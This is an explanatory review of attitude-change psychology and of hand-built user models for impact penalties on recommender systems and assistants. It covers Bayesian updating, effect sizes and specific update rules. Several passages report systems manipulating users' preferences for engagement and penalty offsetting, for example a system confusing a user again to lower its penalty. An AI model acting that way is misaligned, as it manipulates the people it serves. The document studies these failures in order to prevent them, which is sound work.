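# Psychological theories of attitude change as building blocks for hand-built user models

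## What a user model is and what an impact penalty needs from it

Attitude change is the branch of social psychology that studies how people come to like or dislike things, and to believe or doubt them. Researchers have described how people weigh evidence or argue away what they would rather not accept, and how they think a message through or judge it by surface features. People also like things more once they have encountered them, and believe statements more once they have heard them. These findings are useful to designers of AI systems because a recommender system (software that picks what appears in a feed) or a conversational assistant can change what its users like and believe as a by-product of its work. A designer who wants to discourage such changes must first predict them with a user model, which describes a user's internal state, how that state produces behaviour, and how it changes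 with what the system shows.

Suppose a feed shows one user the claim that magnesium tablets help people sleep thirty times in a month. The posts hold her attention, so the feed earns reward for showing them, but the posts after the first add no evidence. She will probably be more confident in the claim at the end of the month than at the start. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies and found that people rate repeated statements as somewhat truer than new ones. A designer who wants to penalize the feed for this change must specify what changed and by how much.

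### Attitude, belief and preference

An attitude is a person's general evaluation of a target, which can be almost anything. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, arrived at this definition by keeping what several competing definitions share. The evaluation ranges from unfavourable to favourable. Here the target is magnesium tablets, and the attitude is how much the user favours them. A belief is the probability she gives to a claim being true, in this case that the tablets help people sleep.

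Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes*, distinguish attitudes from beliefs because people can check at least some beliefs against outside facts, while most attitudes simply vary from one judge to the next. They keep this distinction while considering how close the two can be: favouring the tablets, for example, is not far from thinking that they are probably good. A designer could therefore make the penalty exempt a shift in belief towards what clinical trials have found, but no trial can establish whether the user ought to like tablets.

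A preference compares options, as when she would take magnesium over herbal tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes ranking X against Y from evaluating X alone. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) proposed a much wider sense that includes any mental process that brings about liking or disliking. The narrow sense serves a penalty better. If the feed makes her fonder of both magnesium and herbal tea by the same amount, her two attitudes have changed but her choice between them has not. Recommender models usually represent a preference as a vector, a list of numbers that is combined with a similar list describing an item to give that item a score.

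### The parts of a user model

A user model has four parts. The state holds whatever the designer wants to track about the user, such as her belief about magnesium. A behaviour rule gives the probability of each action in a given state, such as tapping on a post or buying magnesium tablets. An update rule gives her next state from her current state and the last thing she saw. The parameters are the numbers in these rules, and they may differ from person to person.

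People do not always act on what they think, and a designer who assumes they do can easily neglect the behaviour rule. Tormala and Rucker recount a 1934 study in which hotel and restaurant owners across the United States expressed far more negative attitudes to serving a Chinese couple than they showed when such a couple arrived. A designer who infers users' beliefs from their clicks has to get the link between thought and action right.

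For belief there is a standard update rule to start from, Bayes' rule, and it takes its simplest form in log odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a belief of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a favourable sleep trial is three times as probable if magnesium works. The odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, a belief of 0.43. A second, independent trial of the same strength brings them to 9:4, a belief of 0.69. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

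log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio

With natural logarithms the user starts at −1.39, and each trial adds 1.10, which takes her to −0.29 and then to 0.81.

Now consider a post that only repeats what she has read. If she knows that the feed repeats whatever holds attention, the repeat is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. Its likelihood ratio is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and a strict Bayesian would not move. Any effect of repetition on a real person therefore needs a term of its own. The crudest possible version says that each repeat adds a constant k to the log odds:

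xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + k

Here xₜ is her log odds at time t. If k is 0.2, a number invented for illustration, one repeat raises her belief from 0.50 to 0.55.

This is a hand-built rule, which the designer writes down from theory. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, built such rules for recommender systems and warned that theirs need empirical validation before being applied to a real system. The main alternative is to learn the rules from logs of what users saw and chose, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A designer can also have a language model play the user. But Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six models with 391 British participants and found that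 none could reproduce the participants' starting opinions or update faithfully from opinions it had made up itself.

Anyone can read hand-built rules and dispute a single number in them, but a wrong value of k makes the model wrong for every user.

### The penalty and its baseline

An impact penalty is a cost in an AI system's objective for changing something that the task did not require it to change. The idea comes from work on side effects, where the standard example is a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into a baseline and a measure of distance from it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, used the same structure as a general formula that covers most proposals. Applied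 to a user, it reads:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(xₜ, bₜ)

In this formula, xₜ is the user's state as the model predicts it, bₜ is the baseline (the state she would have been in under some reference policy), d is a distance between them, and the weight λ is how much task reward the designer will give up to avoid one unit of change. Suppose showing the magnesium post a second time gains 0.3 in attention and shifts her log odds by 0.2. If λ is 2, the penalty is 0.4, which is more than the gain, so the feed scores higher if it doesn't show the post again.

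The choice of baseline matters because people also change their minds for reasons unconnected with the feed. The simplest baseline is the user's state on the first day. If she later reads in a newspaper that a large trial found no benefit, her belief falls and her distance from the baseline grows. The feed can then reduce its penalty by pressing the old claim on her again. Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour in a simple simulated sushi restaurant, where an agent with a starting-state baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

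A second option is the inaction baseline, the state the user would have reached if the system had done nothing from the start. This removes the penalty for the newspaper article but creates another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Their agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. It then puts the vase back to avoid the penalty, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Similarly, an assistant that correctly tells a user that two of her medicines interact is rewarded for the answer, then penalized for every day she remembers it. Confusing her again would reduce the penalty.

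The stepwise version compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the system had stayed silent only at the last step. Each change is therefore penalized once, when it happens, and undoing it does not cancel the penalty. This version misses delayed effects unless the designer simulates both branches forward and compares the results. For a human user, that simulation needs an update rule that predicts the user's state accurately over the next week as well as the next minute.

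Doing nothing can be harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a motorway, and an assistant that falls silent when someone asks about an overdose could also do harm. Other reference policies are possible, such as the random recommender that Carroll and colleagues used to approximate how preferences would drift without a recommender's influence. In experiments with real people, the baseline can be a comparison group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports belief changes after contact with an AI as odds ratios against participants in a condition without one, so changes that would have happened anyway are not attributed to the AI.

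### Four things the charge depends on

The distance in the formula is only as accurate as the predicted state. To predict that state, the designer needs to know not only that repetition has an effect, but also the effect's direction and size, how it grows with more repetition, and how long it lasts.

An impact penalty first needs the user model to predict the direction and size of a change in attitude. In the example above, if k is really 0.1, the penalty for the second showing falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the post becomes worth showing. An error of a factor of two, which would concern few readers of a psychology journal, reverses the feed's decision. Yes-or-no measures can't supply the size of a change. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) points out that asking whether a user accepted an AI's answer misses people who keep their stance on an issue but move closer to the other side.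 A penalty built on such a measure would be zero for these people, and would be the same for a slight change of stance as for a complete conversion.

Most experiments don't show a designer how an effect changes with the dose. A typical study of repetition shows people some statements, later mixes these with new ones, and compares the truth ratings. Suppose one such study finds that the first repeat adds 0.2 to the log odds. If every further repeat adds as much, ten repeats take a belief of 0.50 to 0.88. If each adds half as much as the one before, the belief stops at about 0.60. Both rules fit the study, because it measured only one repeat. EBSCO's reference article *Illusory truth effect* supports the second kind of curve. It describes a 2020 study with up to 27 repetitions and reports that the largest gain came when people met a statement for the second time.

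When an impact penalty is applied at each time step, the total grows with how long a shift in attitude lasts. A shift of 0.2 that fades overnight adds a tiny fraction of what the same shift would add if it persisted for a year. Yet many experiments take their last measurement minutes after the message, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of belief change in conversations with manipulative chatbots, lists this among its limitations. The problem goes back to the concept of an attitude, which Albarracin and colleagues define as covering both evaluations stored in memory and judgements formed on the spot, so a rating taken straight after a message could be either.

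### Reading the evidence

Psychologists usually report an effect as a standardized effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. Ye and colleagues found a g of 0.37 for repetition. If truth ratings on a six-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, that is a difference of about 0.56 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64% of new ones. Standardizing lets researchers compare studies that use different scales, but a designer has to convert the effect size back into rating points before using it in an update rule.

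The figure of 0.37 is an average, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.30 to 0.44, is narrow. That can mislead. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* warns that the confidence interval measures how precisely researchers know the average and says nothing about how far the effect varies from study to study. Such real variation, beyond what chance in sampling would produce, is heterogeneity. Its usual measure is τ, the standard deviation of the true effects. A designer is about to apply the effect in a setting that no one has studied, so the relevant range is the prediction interval, where the true effect in a new setting should fall. The usual formula, as *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* sets it out, is:

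average ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is close to 2 when there are many studies. Ye and colleagues estimated τ² at 0.071 within studies and 0.131 between them, and the standard error of the average at 0.036. The square root of the summed variances is about 0.45, which gives a prediction interval from roughly −0.5 to 1.3. The formula assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so the negative end is weak evidence that repetition ever makes people doubt a claim. The effects do vary widely, but some of that variation is predictable. Features such as the type of statement and the task people did when they first saw it accounted for about 37% of the variance between studies, so a designer who can describe the feed in those terms may be able to use a narrower range.

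Publication bias distorts the average effect. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.2 and many small studies test it, each with two groups of 25 people. A positive result in one of these studies is statistically significant only if the observed d exceeds about 0.57. If journals publish only significant positive results, every published estimate will be at least 2.8 times the true effect, even if no one cheated. Ye and colleagues saw signs of this bias in the repetition literature, which had fewer small studies with null or negative results than expected. Their estimate of 0.37 includes a statistical correction for it.

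A direct replication avoids relying on a correction. Researchers repeat the original procedure as closely as they can on new people. *What is replication?* stresses that this differs from rerunning the analysis on the old data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) replicated 274 published claims, with samples large enough that most replications were almost certain to detect an effect of the original size. They obtained a significant result in the original direction for 55% of the claims. The change in effect size matters more for a penalty. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications (from about 0.5 to 0.2 in units of d). Some decline was expected, since the team had picked only positive results to repeat. Even so, an effect can pass a replication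 test and still be less than half as large as first reported, and a designer who took k from the original paper would then penalize the feed at more than twice the proper rate.

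## Update rules already used to simulate users of recommender systems

A designer who needs an update rule for preferences can start from three that Curmei and colleagues wrote. One covers mere exposure, one covers operant conditioning (people return to what has rewarded them) and one covers hedonic adaptation (pleasure and displeasure fade back to a usual level). All three act on the same simple user. Her preference is a vector π, each item has a fixed vector v, and her rating of an item is the inner product of the two plus some random noise:

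rating = π · v + noise

The inner product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, the first entry could stand for supplements and the second for cooking. If the user from the magnesium example starts at (0, 1), she then rates a cooking video at (0, 1) as 1 and a supplement video at (1, 0) as 0.

### Mere exposure as a step towards the item

The mere-exposure rule moves her preference a fixed fraction γ of the way towards whatever the feed shows:

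πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + γ(vₜ − πₜ)

At γ = 0.1, the first showing of the supplement video moves her from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.9), and the second moves her to (0.19, 0.81). Each showing leaves 90% of the remaining distance, so after ten showings 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original distance is left, and she is at about (0.65, 0.35). The first showing raises her rating of the video by 0.1 and the tenth by only about 0.04, which is more believable than a constant increase.

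Her rating of cooking videos has meanwhile dropped from 1 to 0.35, although the feed has shown her nothing about cooking. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) object to the rule in *Ex2Vec* because a person can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. A penalty based on the rule would hold the feed responsible for a loss of interest in cooking that may never have happened.

There is a second problem, which appears when one works out what the rule does to the rating of the item on display. Leaving out the noise:

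new rating = (1 − γ) · old rating + γ · |v|²

Here |v| is the length of the item's vector. The rating approaches |v|² from either side. If |v| is 1 and the user already rates the video at 2, another showing lowers her rating to 1.9. So the rule produces a mere-exposure effect only for items she rates below |v|², and showing her items she rates above that level lowers her ratings. The vectors in a real recommender are fitted without regard to this threshold, so a designer would need to check how many ratings lie above it.

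The rule also omits forgetting. Preferences change only when the user sees an item, so a shift in January lasts through December unless the feed shows something else.

### Surprise and operant conditioning

B. F. Skinner found that a hungry rat that gets food for pressing a button will press it more and more often. Curmei and colleagues apply this finding to feeds by assuming that users compare each item with what they have come to expect. The expected rating is a weighted average of past ratings, with weight δ on the latest, δ² on the one before, and so on. If δ is 0.5 and a user's last two ratings were 0.1 and then 0.4, the expected rating is (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1) / 0.75 = 0.3.

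The paper's formula for surprise is the arctangent of the expected rating minus the current one. This has the wrong sign. If she rates the next video at 0.8, the printed formula gives arctan(−0.5) = −0.46, a disappointment, although the video was better than she expected. The accompanying text describes users moving towards items that surprise them pleasantly, and the simulation results make sense only on that reading. The formula should be:

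surprise = arctan(current rating − expected rating)

The rule then moves her preference towards the item after a good surprise and towards its opposite, −v, after a bad one. The size of the step depends on the size of the surprise:

πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + γ · |surprise| · (sign(surprise) · vₜ − πₜ)

With γ = 0.1 and a surprise of 0.46, she moves 4.6% of the way to the video.

Curmei and colleagues make a smaller error in the same place. They give the arctangent's range as −1 to 1 and use it to prove that preferences stay bounded, but the range is about −1.57 to 1.57. Dividing the arctangent by 1.57 fixes this. The error is harmless in their simulations, where γ is 0.1, because the largest possible step is still only 16% of the way.

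Under this rule, bad surprises move preferences further than good ones, an unintended effect of the geometry. If a user's preference is 0.8v, where v has length 1, it is 0.2 from v but 1.8 from −v, so a disappointment moves it nine times as far as an equally large pleasant surprise. Curmei and colleagues noticed the asymmetry and suggested weakening the response to negative surprise. They also concede that operant conditioning is a theory of behaviour and applies to preferences only if one assumes that the two move together.

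### Hedonic adaptation

The third rule pulls the user back towards a resting preference h, whatever the feed shows:

πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + γ(h − πₜ)

This adds the forgetting that mere exposure lacks. The simulations set γ to 0.01 here, which closes half the gap to h in about 69 steps. Each step is one recommendation, so half of a shift would fade in about a week for someone who sees ten items a day and in about 17 hours for someone who sees a hundred. Memory of a feed probably doesn't work like that, so a designer who wants to know how long a shift lasts should rewrite the rule to measure time in days.

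The experiments that Curmei and colleagues cite in support of the rule don't quite match it. In one, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale over three days. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it. In a third, the drop was about 12 points over three short viewings of a painting. All three measure people tiring of a particular thing while they are exposed to it. The rule doesn't model this tiring. It moves the whole preference vector, and if h gives the song a higher score than the listener's current preferences do, the rule makes her like the song more.

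### What the simulated users do

Curmei and colleagues ran each rule with several recommenders and up to 5,000 random items. One recommender always showed the same item, one picked items at random, and a "greedy" one picked the item it predicted the user would rate highest. Others used softmax, which picks highly rated items more often but can still pick the others.

Mere-exposure users converge on a single item if the recommender is constant or greedy. If it recommends at random, their preferences stay near zero because the items pull them in every direction. If it uses softmax, their preferences wander through the space of items, and the recommendations change with them.

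Operant conditioning produces cycles. When a greedy recommender finds an item the user likes slightly more than she expected, her preference moves towards it, so the recommender shows it again. This continues until her expectations catch up. A slightly disappointing rating then pushes her preference towards −v. Because the recommender goes on showing the item, each rating falls further below her remembered average, until she has almost no preference. Once her expectations have fallen far enough, another item exceeds them and the cycle starts again. As far as the authors knew, no psychologist had reported such cycles. They saw this as a possible weakness in their formula and a reason to test it on a working recommender.

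Hedonic adaptation on its own returns every user to her resting preference under any recommender. Combined with mere exposure, it limits how far exposure can move her from that preference. If the feed showed one item forever, with γ at 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for adaptation, her preference would settle about 91% of the way from her resting preference to the item.

All these patterns persisted when the recommender could see the user's true preferences, so they come from the update rules and not from errors in estimating those preferences.

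Curmei and colleagues also simulated a recommender "with momentum", which shows only items lying in the direction the user's preference has just moved. It does worse than softmax for a user with fixed tastes. For a mere-exposure user, it scores higher than softmax on both engagement and the diversity of what the user consumes, because it moves the user around the item space faster. This matters for designing penalties, because a platform that measured only engagement and diversity would conclude that the manipulative system was better.

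### The step that nobody took

Curmei and colleagues present their three rules mainly as examples of a method. In this method, a modeller states a psychological effect, reviews the evidence for it, formalizes it, derives predictions by theory or simulation, and tests those predictions on data from a deployed recommender. They note that they did not perform the last step, so their γ of 0.1 is a simulation setting rather than an estimate. Some of the evidence they review suggests that no single value of γ would fit every case. In one advertising-style experiment, each exposure added 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but only 0.03 when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

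They also warn that their rules don't distinguish between showing an item and having the user consume it. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, reports that the articles displayed were considerably more varied than the ones readers clicked. Entropy, a measure of how evenly choices are spread, was 0.835 for exposure and 0.540 for clicks. A mere-exposure rule would therefore change a simulated reader's attitudes quite differently if it counted everything on the screen instead of only her clicks.

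### Preferences without a ceiling

Although they had no data, Curmei and colleagues used their method to criticize other models, especially those in which a user's interest grows without limit. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) give each item its own interest score. In their simulation, a click raises the score of a displayed item by a small amount, and the lack of a click lowers it by the same amount. A higher score makes the next click more likely, so interest reinforces itself. With 100 items shown five at a time, every recommender except a random one soon settled on five items, which also became the user's strongest interests. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items.

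Their paper also treats a simpler version, in which each showing changes the interest μ in a straight-line way:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

This is the same equation as for ratings under mere exposure, with k = −γ and b = γ|v|². If k is −0.1, interest settles at a fixed level. If k is +0.1 and b is zero, fifty showings multiply interest by about 117. The sign of k alone can therefore determine whether interest settles or grows without limit, and neither research team had measured k.

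Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, tried to make the drift more realistic. In their model, users are most suggestible about things they like moderately, and the drift fades once they have a firm opinion. Preferences still don't settle, because the model defines a user's chance of liking an item she is inclined towards as always higher than the system's current estimate of it. Suppose the system predicts 67% and her true probability of liking the item is 83%. When the system learns from her response and raises its estimate, the definition sets her probability above the new estimate too. Curmei and colleagues object that this gets the causation wrong, because in the model the system's internal estimate directly changes what the user wants.

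Their other objection is that unlimited interest is implausible. Jiang and colleagues show that their own results carry over to bounded scales, where interest creeps towards the edge of the scale. In their simulation a score of 3 means a 95% chance of a click, so a score that grows without limit only means a probability that approaches 1. The objection is therefore stronger if it is about whether real people ever become almost certain to choose one kind of content. Curmei and colleagues think this unlikely, and some evidence supports them. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, start from two conflicting findings. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up at increasingly extreme content, but records of real users suggest that most people who reach such content get there by other routes, such as links from other websites.

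Modellers still write these rules by hand. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) pulls each user's opinion towards the recommended content and back towards a fixed inner belief, which amounts to mere exposure plus hedonic adaptation. It also includes the influence of neighbours and of the user's opinions on related topics. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user's opinion as a mixture of an innate opinion and the recommendation, and a recommender that adapts to the user can make that opinion oscillate.

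### Penalizing shifts from a baseline

Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders with an impact penalty on preference shifts. They named two "safe shifts" and penalized departures from them, without trying to define a bad shift. The first is the user's initial preference, called the starting-state baseline, and the second is the drift under a random recommender, which they call the natural shift.

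They measure distance through engagement. Take the items the user actually chose, score them with her current preferences, score them again with the baseline preferences, and subtract. If she now loves what she would otherwise have ignored, the difference is large. Write R for engagement under current preferences, R₀ for the same items under her initial preferences and Rₙ for the same items under her natural preferences. With penalty weights a and b, the objective is:

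R − a(R − R₀) − b(R − Rₙ) = (1 − a − b)R + aR₀ + bRₙ

The experiments gave R, R₀ and Rₙ equal weight, which corresponds to a = b = 1/3. (One of the paper's printed algorithms adds the distance to the reward. The objective subtracts it, and subtracting is correct.)

Neither R₀ nor Rₙ depends on what the user wants now. They reward the feed for showing things that would have suited her at the baseline, and discourage preference change only indirectly. Although the measure is called a distance, it can be negative, and it can be zero for two quite different preferences if the chosen items have the same value under both.

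In the simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle. Users begin near 130°, and Carroll and colleagues made their choices more predictable around 80° and, especially, 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. Under a random recommender, most users drift towards 80°. Carroll and colleagues then trained two kinds of recommender on these users. A myopic one optimized only for the next choice, and the other used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to maximize long-run engagement. In this first test, both had access to the simulated users' true dynamics.

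| Recommender | Engagement (R) | Under initial preferences (R₀) | Under natural preferences (Rₙ) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unpenalized | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, unpenalized | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized reinforcement learning got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences toward items they would initially have slightly disliked. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05, but this gain is less impressive than it looks because the penalized system was trained to maximize exactly that sum. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which the paper calls slight but a company might not. The last row also contains a negative distance, which means the chosen items matched users' initial preferences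 (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28).

The random-recommender baseline also has to suit the update rule, and it works poorly with the mere-exposure rule. If random items pull a user equally in all directions, then at γ = 0.1 fifty of them leave about half a percent of her original preference. Her "natural" self would have almost no tastes, so a penalty for departing from it would fall on a feed that left her preferences unchanged. This problem does not arise in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, because their users follow a different rule.

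### Learning the dynamics

Carroll and colleagues trained a model to learn how preferences change because they thought it too strong to assume that a designer already knows. The model uses a history of what the recommender showed and what the user picked to estimate the user's next preference. It then predicts the user's next choice from that estimate and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. Because the model never observes preferences directly, many different preferences could explain the same clicks. To narrow them down, the designer must still write by hand the behaviour rule that links preferences to choices.

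Carroll and colleagues checked their estimates on simulated users, because only simulated users have true preferences that can be looked up. They wrote a rule for these users by adapting an economic theory of "chosen preferences" by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people lean towards preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy. Curmei and colleagues criticized an earlier version of the work for not examining whether this theory describes people using recommenders. The experiment shows that the method can recover a hand-written rule from 7,500 short simulated histories. It is not yet known whether the method could recover what real users do, and Carroll and colleagues expect real users to be more complicated.

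The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but got some of their scores wrong. For the recommender trained by reinforcement learning against the learned model without a penalty, it estimated a summed score of 7.17, about twice the true score of 3.36. For the penalized recommender, it estimated 15.15, close to the true score of 15.52. The large error was on the manipulative recommender, the one a designer would most want to catch, probably because that recommender moved users into states that the training histories seldom covered. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two finished systems, but a penalty inside a training objective also needs accurate scores.

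### Rules fitted to real listeners

Music streaming offers a partial test on real people, because listeners encounter the same song many times and skip it when they tire of it. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, followed 125,000 users of a streaming service, each of whom had been exposed to at least one of 124 newly released tracks forty times within two months. They counted a song as listened to if it played for at least 30 seconds. The chance of listening rose at first, peaked at about twelve exposures, and then fell. For classic rock albums, which most users would already have known, the chance fell without rising first.

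In the fitted curve, the chance of listening rises only slightly, from about 79% at the start to just under 80% at the peak, then falls to 75% by the fortieth exposure. The curve fits only roughly, and people exposed to a new song forty times in two months are mostly fans with little room to like it more. They also chose most of these exposures themselves, so the data can't separate the effect of repetition from their reasons for listening. Even so, the mere-exposure rule cannot produce the fall.

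The Ex2Vec model, which the same three researchers built a year later at the streaming company Deezer, replaces the rule. It leaves the user's vector alone and changes only her distance from the particular song she has played, so a new favourite costs the old ones nothing. Each play shortens that distance by an amount that fades with time:

distance at time t = starting distance − λ · Σ (t − tⱼ + c)^(−0.5)

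Here tⱼ is the time of play j, the sum runs over all past plays, and the distance cannot go below zero. The constant λ scales the effect of each play, and c keeps very recent plays from counting too heavily. If c is 3, its starting value in the fitting, a play loses half its effect after nine units of time and half of the remainder after another 36. Interest is a quadratic function of distance. It is low for a song that is too unfamiliar, highest at some middle distance, and low again for a song the listener has heard too often.

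Sguerra and colleagues took the forgetting exponent from memory research and fitted most of the other parameters to about 1.5 million interactions. On user-song histories held out from the fitting, Ex2Vec predicted whether the user would play or skip the song with a balanced accuracy of 64.3%, where guessing scores 50%. Assuming that users would repeat their last action scored 59.9%. These results make Ex2Vec better supported than any of the three rules in Curmei and colleagues' paper, but it still leaves a good deal of individual behaviour unexplained. It also treats each song separately. A listener may tire of one song while growing fonder of its genre, and a penalty on preference change would usually apply to genre preferences.

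The later work from Deezer makes the behaviour rule harder to write as well. In *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) examined about 11 million interactions and argued against the common assumption that more plays mean a stronger preference. Someone who has played a song only a few times may dislike it or may not have warmed to it yet, and someone who has played it many times may be nearly sick of it.

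Language models are another replacement for written rules. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 simulated users scroll through recommendations that contained only action and horror films. The users came to rate those genres higher, mainly after more than 20 pages. This resembles mere exposure, but the finding is about language models, and the paper calls for further validation.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that some apparent preference changes are not changes in preference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which the share of celebrity content in users' feeds rose most among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. The study's explanation is that the intervention made the recommender explore, and so learn more about these users. Habit formation fits less well, because it would have repeated people's old viewing patterns,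 whereas the experiment reshaped their feeds across 38 categories. Anyone who fitted γ to such logs could mistake a change in what the recommender had learned for a change in the user.

*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) goes further and models people whose tastes never change. They discover what they like by consuming it, and when a feed keeps showing them similar things, they learn slowly and give shifting, inconsistent evaluations. If the user in the magnesium example is like this, she could be discovering a taste she already had as she grows fonder of supplement videos, and penalizing the shift would hinder that discovery. To distinguish discovery from a change in taste, a designer would want records of what people said they liked at different dates. The 2026 news audit had its readers' stated preferences only as they stood at the end.

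## Near-Bayesian updating and how far evidence moves people

Designers have few measurements of how fast preferences drift, but psychologists have measured how far evidence moves beliefs since the 1960s. They usually start from Bayes' rule in log odds and put a multiplier on each term:

log posterior odds = δ · log prior odds + β · log likelihood ratio

The prior is a person's belief before the evidence, and the posterior is her belief after it. An ideal Bayesian has δ = β = 1. A person with β below 1 underreacts to evidence, and a person with δ below 1 gives too little weight to her prior.

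Suppose one urn holds 75% red balls and another holds 25%. Someone picks an urn and draws a red ball, which is three times as likely from the mostly red urn. The table compares an ideal Bayesian with a person whose δ is 0.61 and β is 0.73, the averages from an experiment on political facts, described below.

| Belief in the mostly red urn before the draw | Ideal Bayesian afterwards | Person with δ = 0.61, β = 0.73 |
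|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

In the first row she moves further than the Bayesian, even though she underreacts to the ball, because she neglects part of her initial doubt. A designer who sees only that row would wrongly conclude that she overreacts to evidence. Many experiments avoid this confusion by starting people at a prior of 0.50, where the log prior odds are zero and δ has no effect.

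### Conservatism and its limits

In Ward Edwards's best-known example, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips each have a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so the odds that the bag is the mostly red one are about 30 to 1, a probability of 0.97. Most people answer between 0.7 and 0.8, an underreaction that Edwards called conservatism. Those answers correspond to a β between 0.25 and 0.41.

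Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of such experiments concluded that underreaction is by far the more common error. But in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that the review included few tests of weak evidence. In its more than 500 experimental treatments with simple two-way signals, from 21 papers, every signal was right at least 60% of the time. Much of what people see in a feed is probably weaker evidence than that.

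They therefore tested 16 signal strengths on 500 people recruited online. Each participant learned the make-up of two decks of cards, saw one card from a randomly chosen deck, and gave the probability of each deck, with a chance of a bonus for accuracy. The weakest card pointed to the right deck 50.5% of the time and the strongest about 95%. If S is the size of the log likelihood ratio, the fitted rule is:

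perceived strength = 0.88 · S^0.76

(One of the paper's equations prints the exponent as −0.24, which is the exponent for the weight, or perceived strength divided by S.) Under this rule, a card that is right 50.5% of the time gets 2.2 times its proper weight. The weight falls to 1.3 at 55% accuracy, 0.86 at 75% and 0.68 at 95%, and people switch from overreaction to underreaction at 64%. Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people are unsure how strong a signal is, so they guess closer to a middling strength. Participants who did worse on a short reasoning test made larger errors in both directions. Similarly, *Bayesian or biased?* found that more analytic thinkers were closer to the Bayesian benchmark on political questions.

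The rule can't explain all of Edwards's result. Even if people treated his twelve chips as a single strong signal, the rule would give a β of about 0.66, well above what he found. The number of signals seems to matter separately. When Augenblick and colleagues showed three cards at once, participants responded too little to the number of cards.

This leaves a designer unsure about a common case, where a feed could present the same evidence as one strong post with an S of 1 or as ten weak posts with an S of 0.1 each. A Bayesian who starts at 0.50 reaches 0.73 either way. Applying the fitted rule post by post gives 0.71 for the single post and 0.82 for the ten, so the feed could move people further by splitting up the evidence. But people also underreact to the number of signals, which would reduce the effect of the ten posts, and the experiment didn't measure what happens when evidence arrives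 gradually over several weeks.

### Learning political facts

In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) estimated both multipliers for political facts. He asked 990 American adults how likely they thought statements were to be true, such as that median household income fell by more than 4% in Barack Obama's first term. A computer then gave them four "true" or "false" signals, and they knew each had a three-in-four chance of being right. They gave a new probability after each signal and could earn more by reporting their real beliefs. Participants also judged whether their own score on an earlier quiz was in the top half. A second experiment with 395 people included a question about the length of a winter day in Doha.

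| Subject | δ | β |
|---|---|---|
| Political facts, first experiment | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Own quiz score, first experiment | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Political facts, second experiment | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Length of a day in Doha, second experiment | 0.57 | 0.85 |

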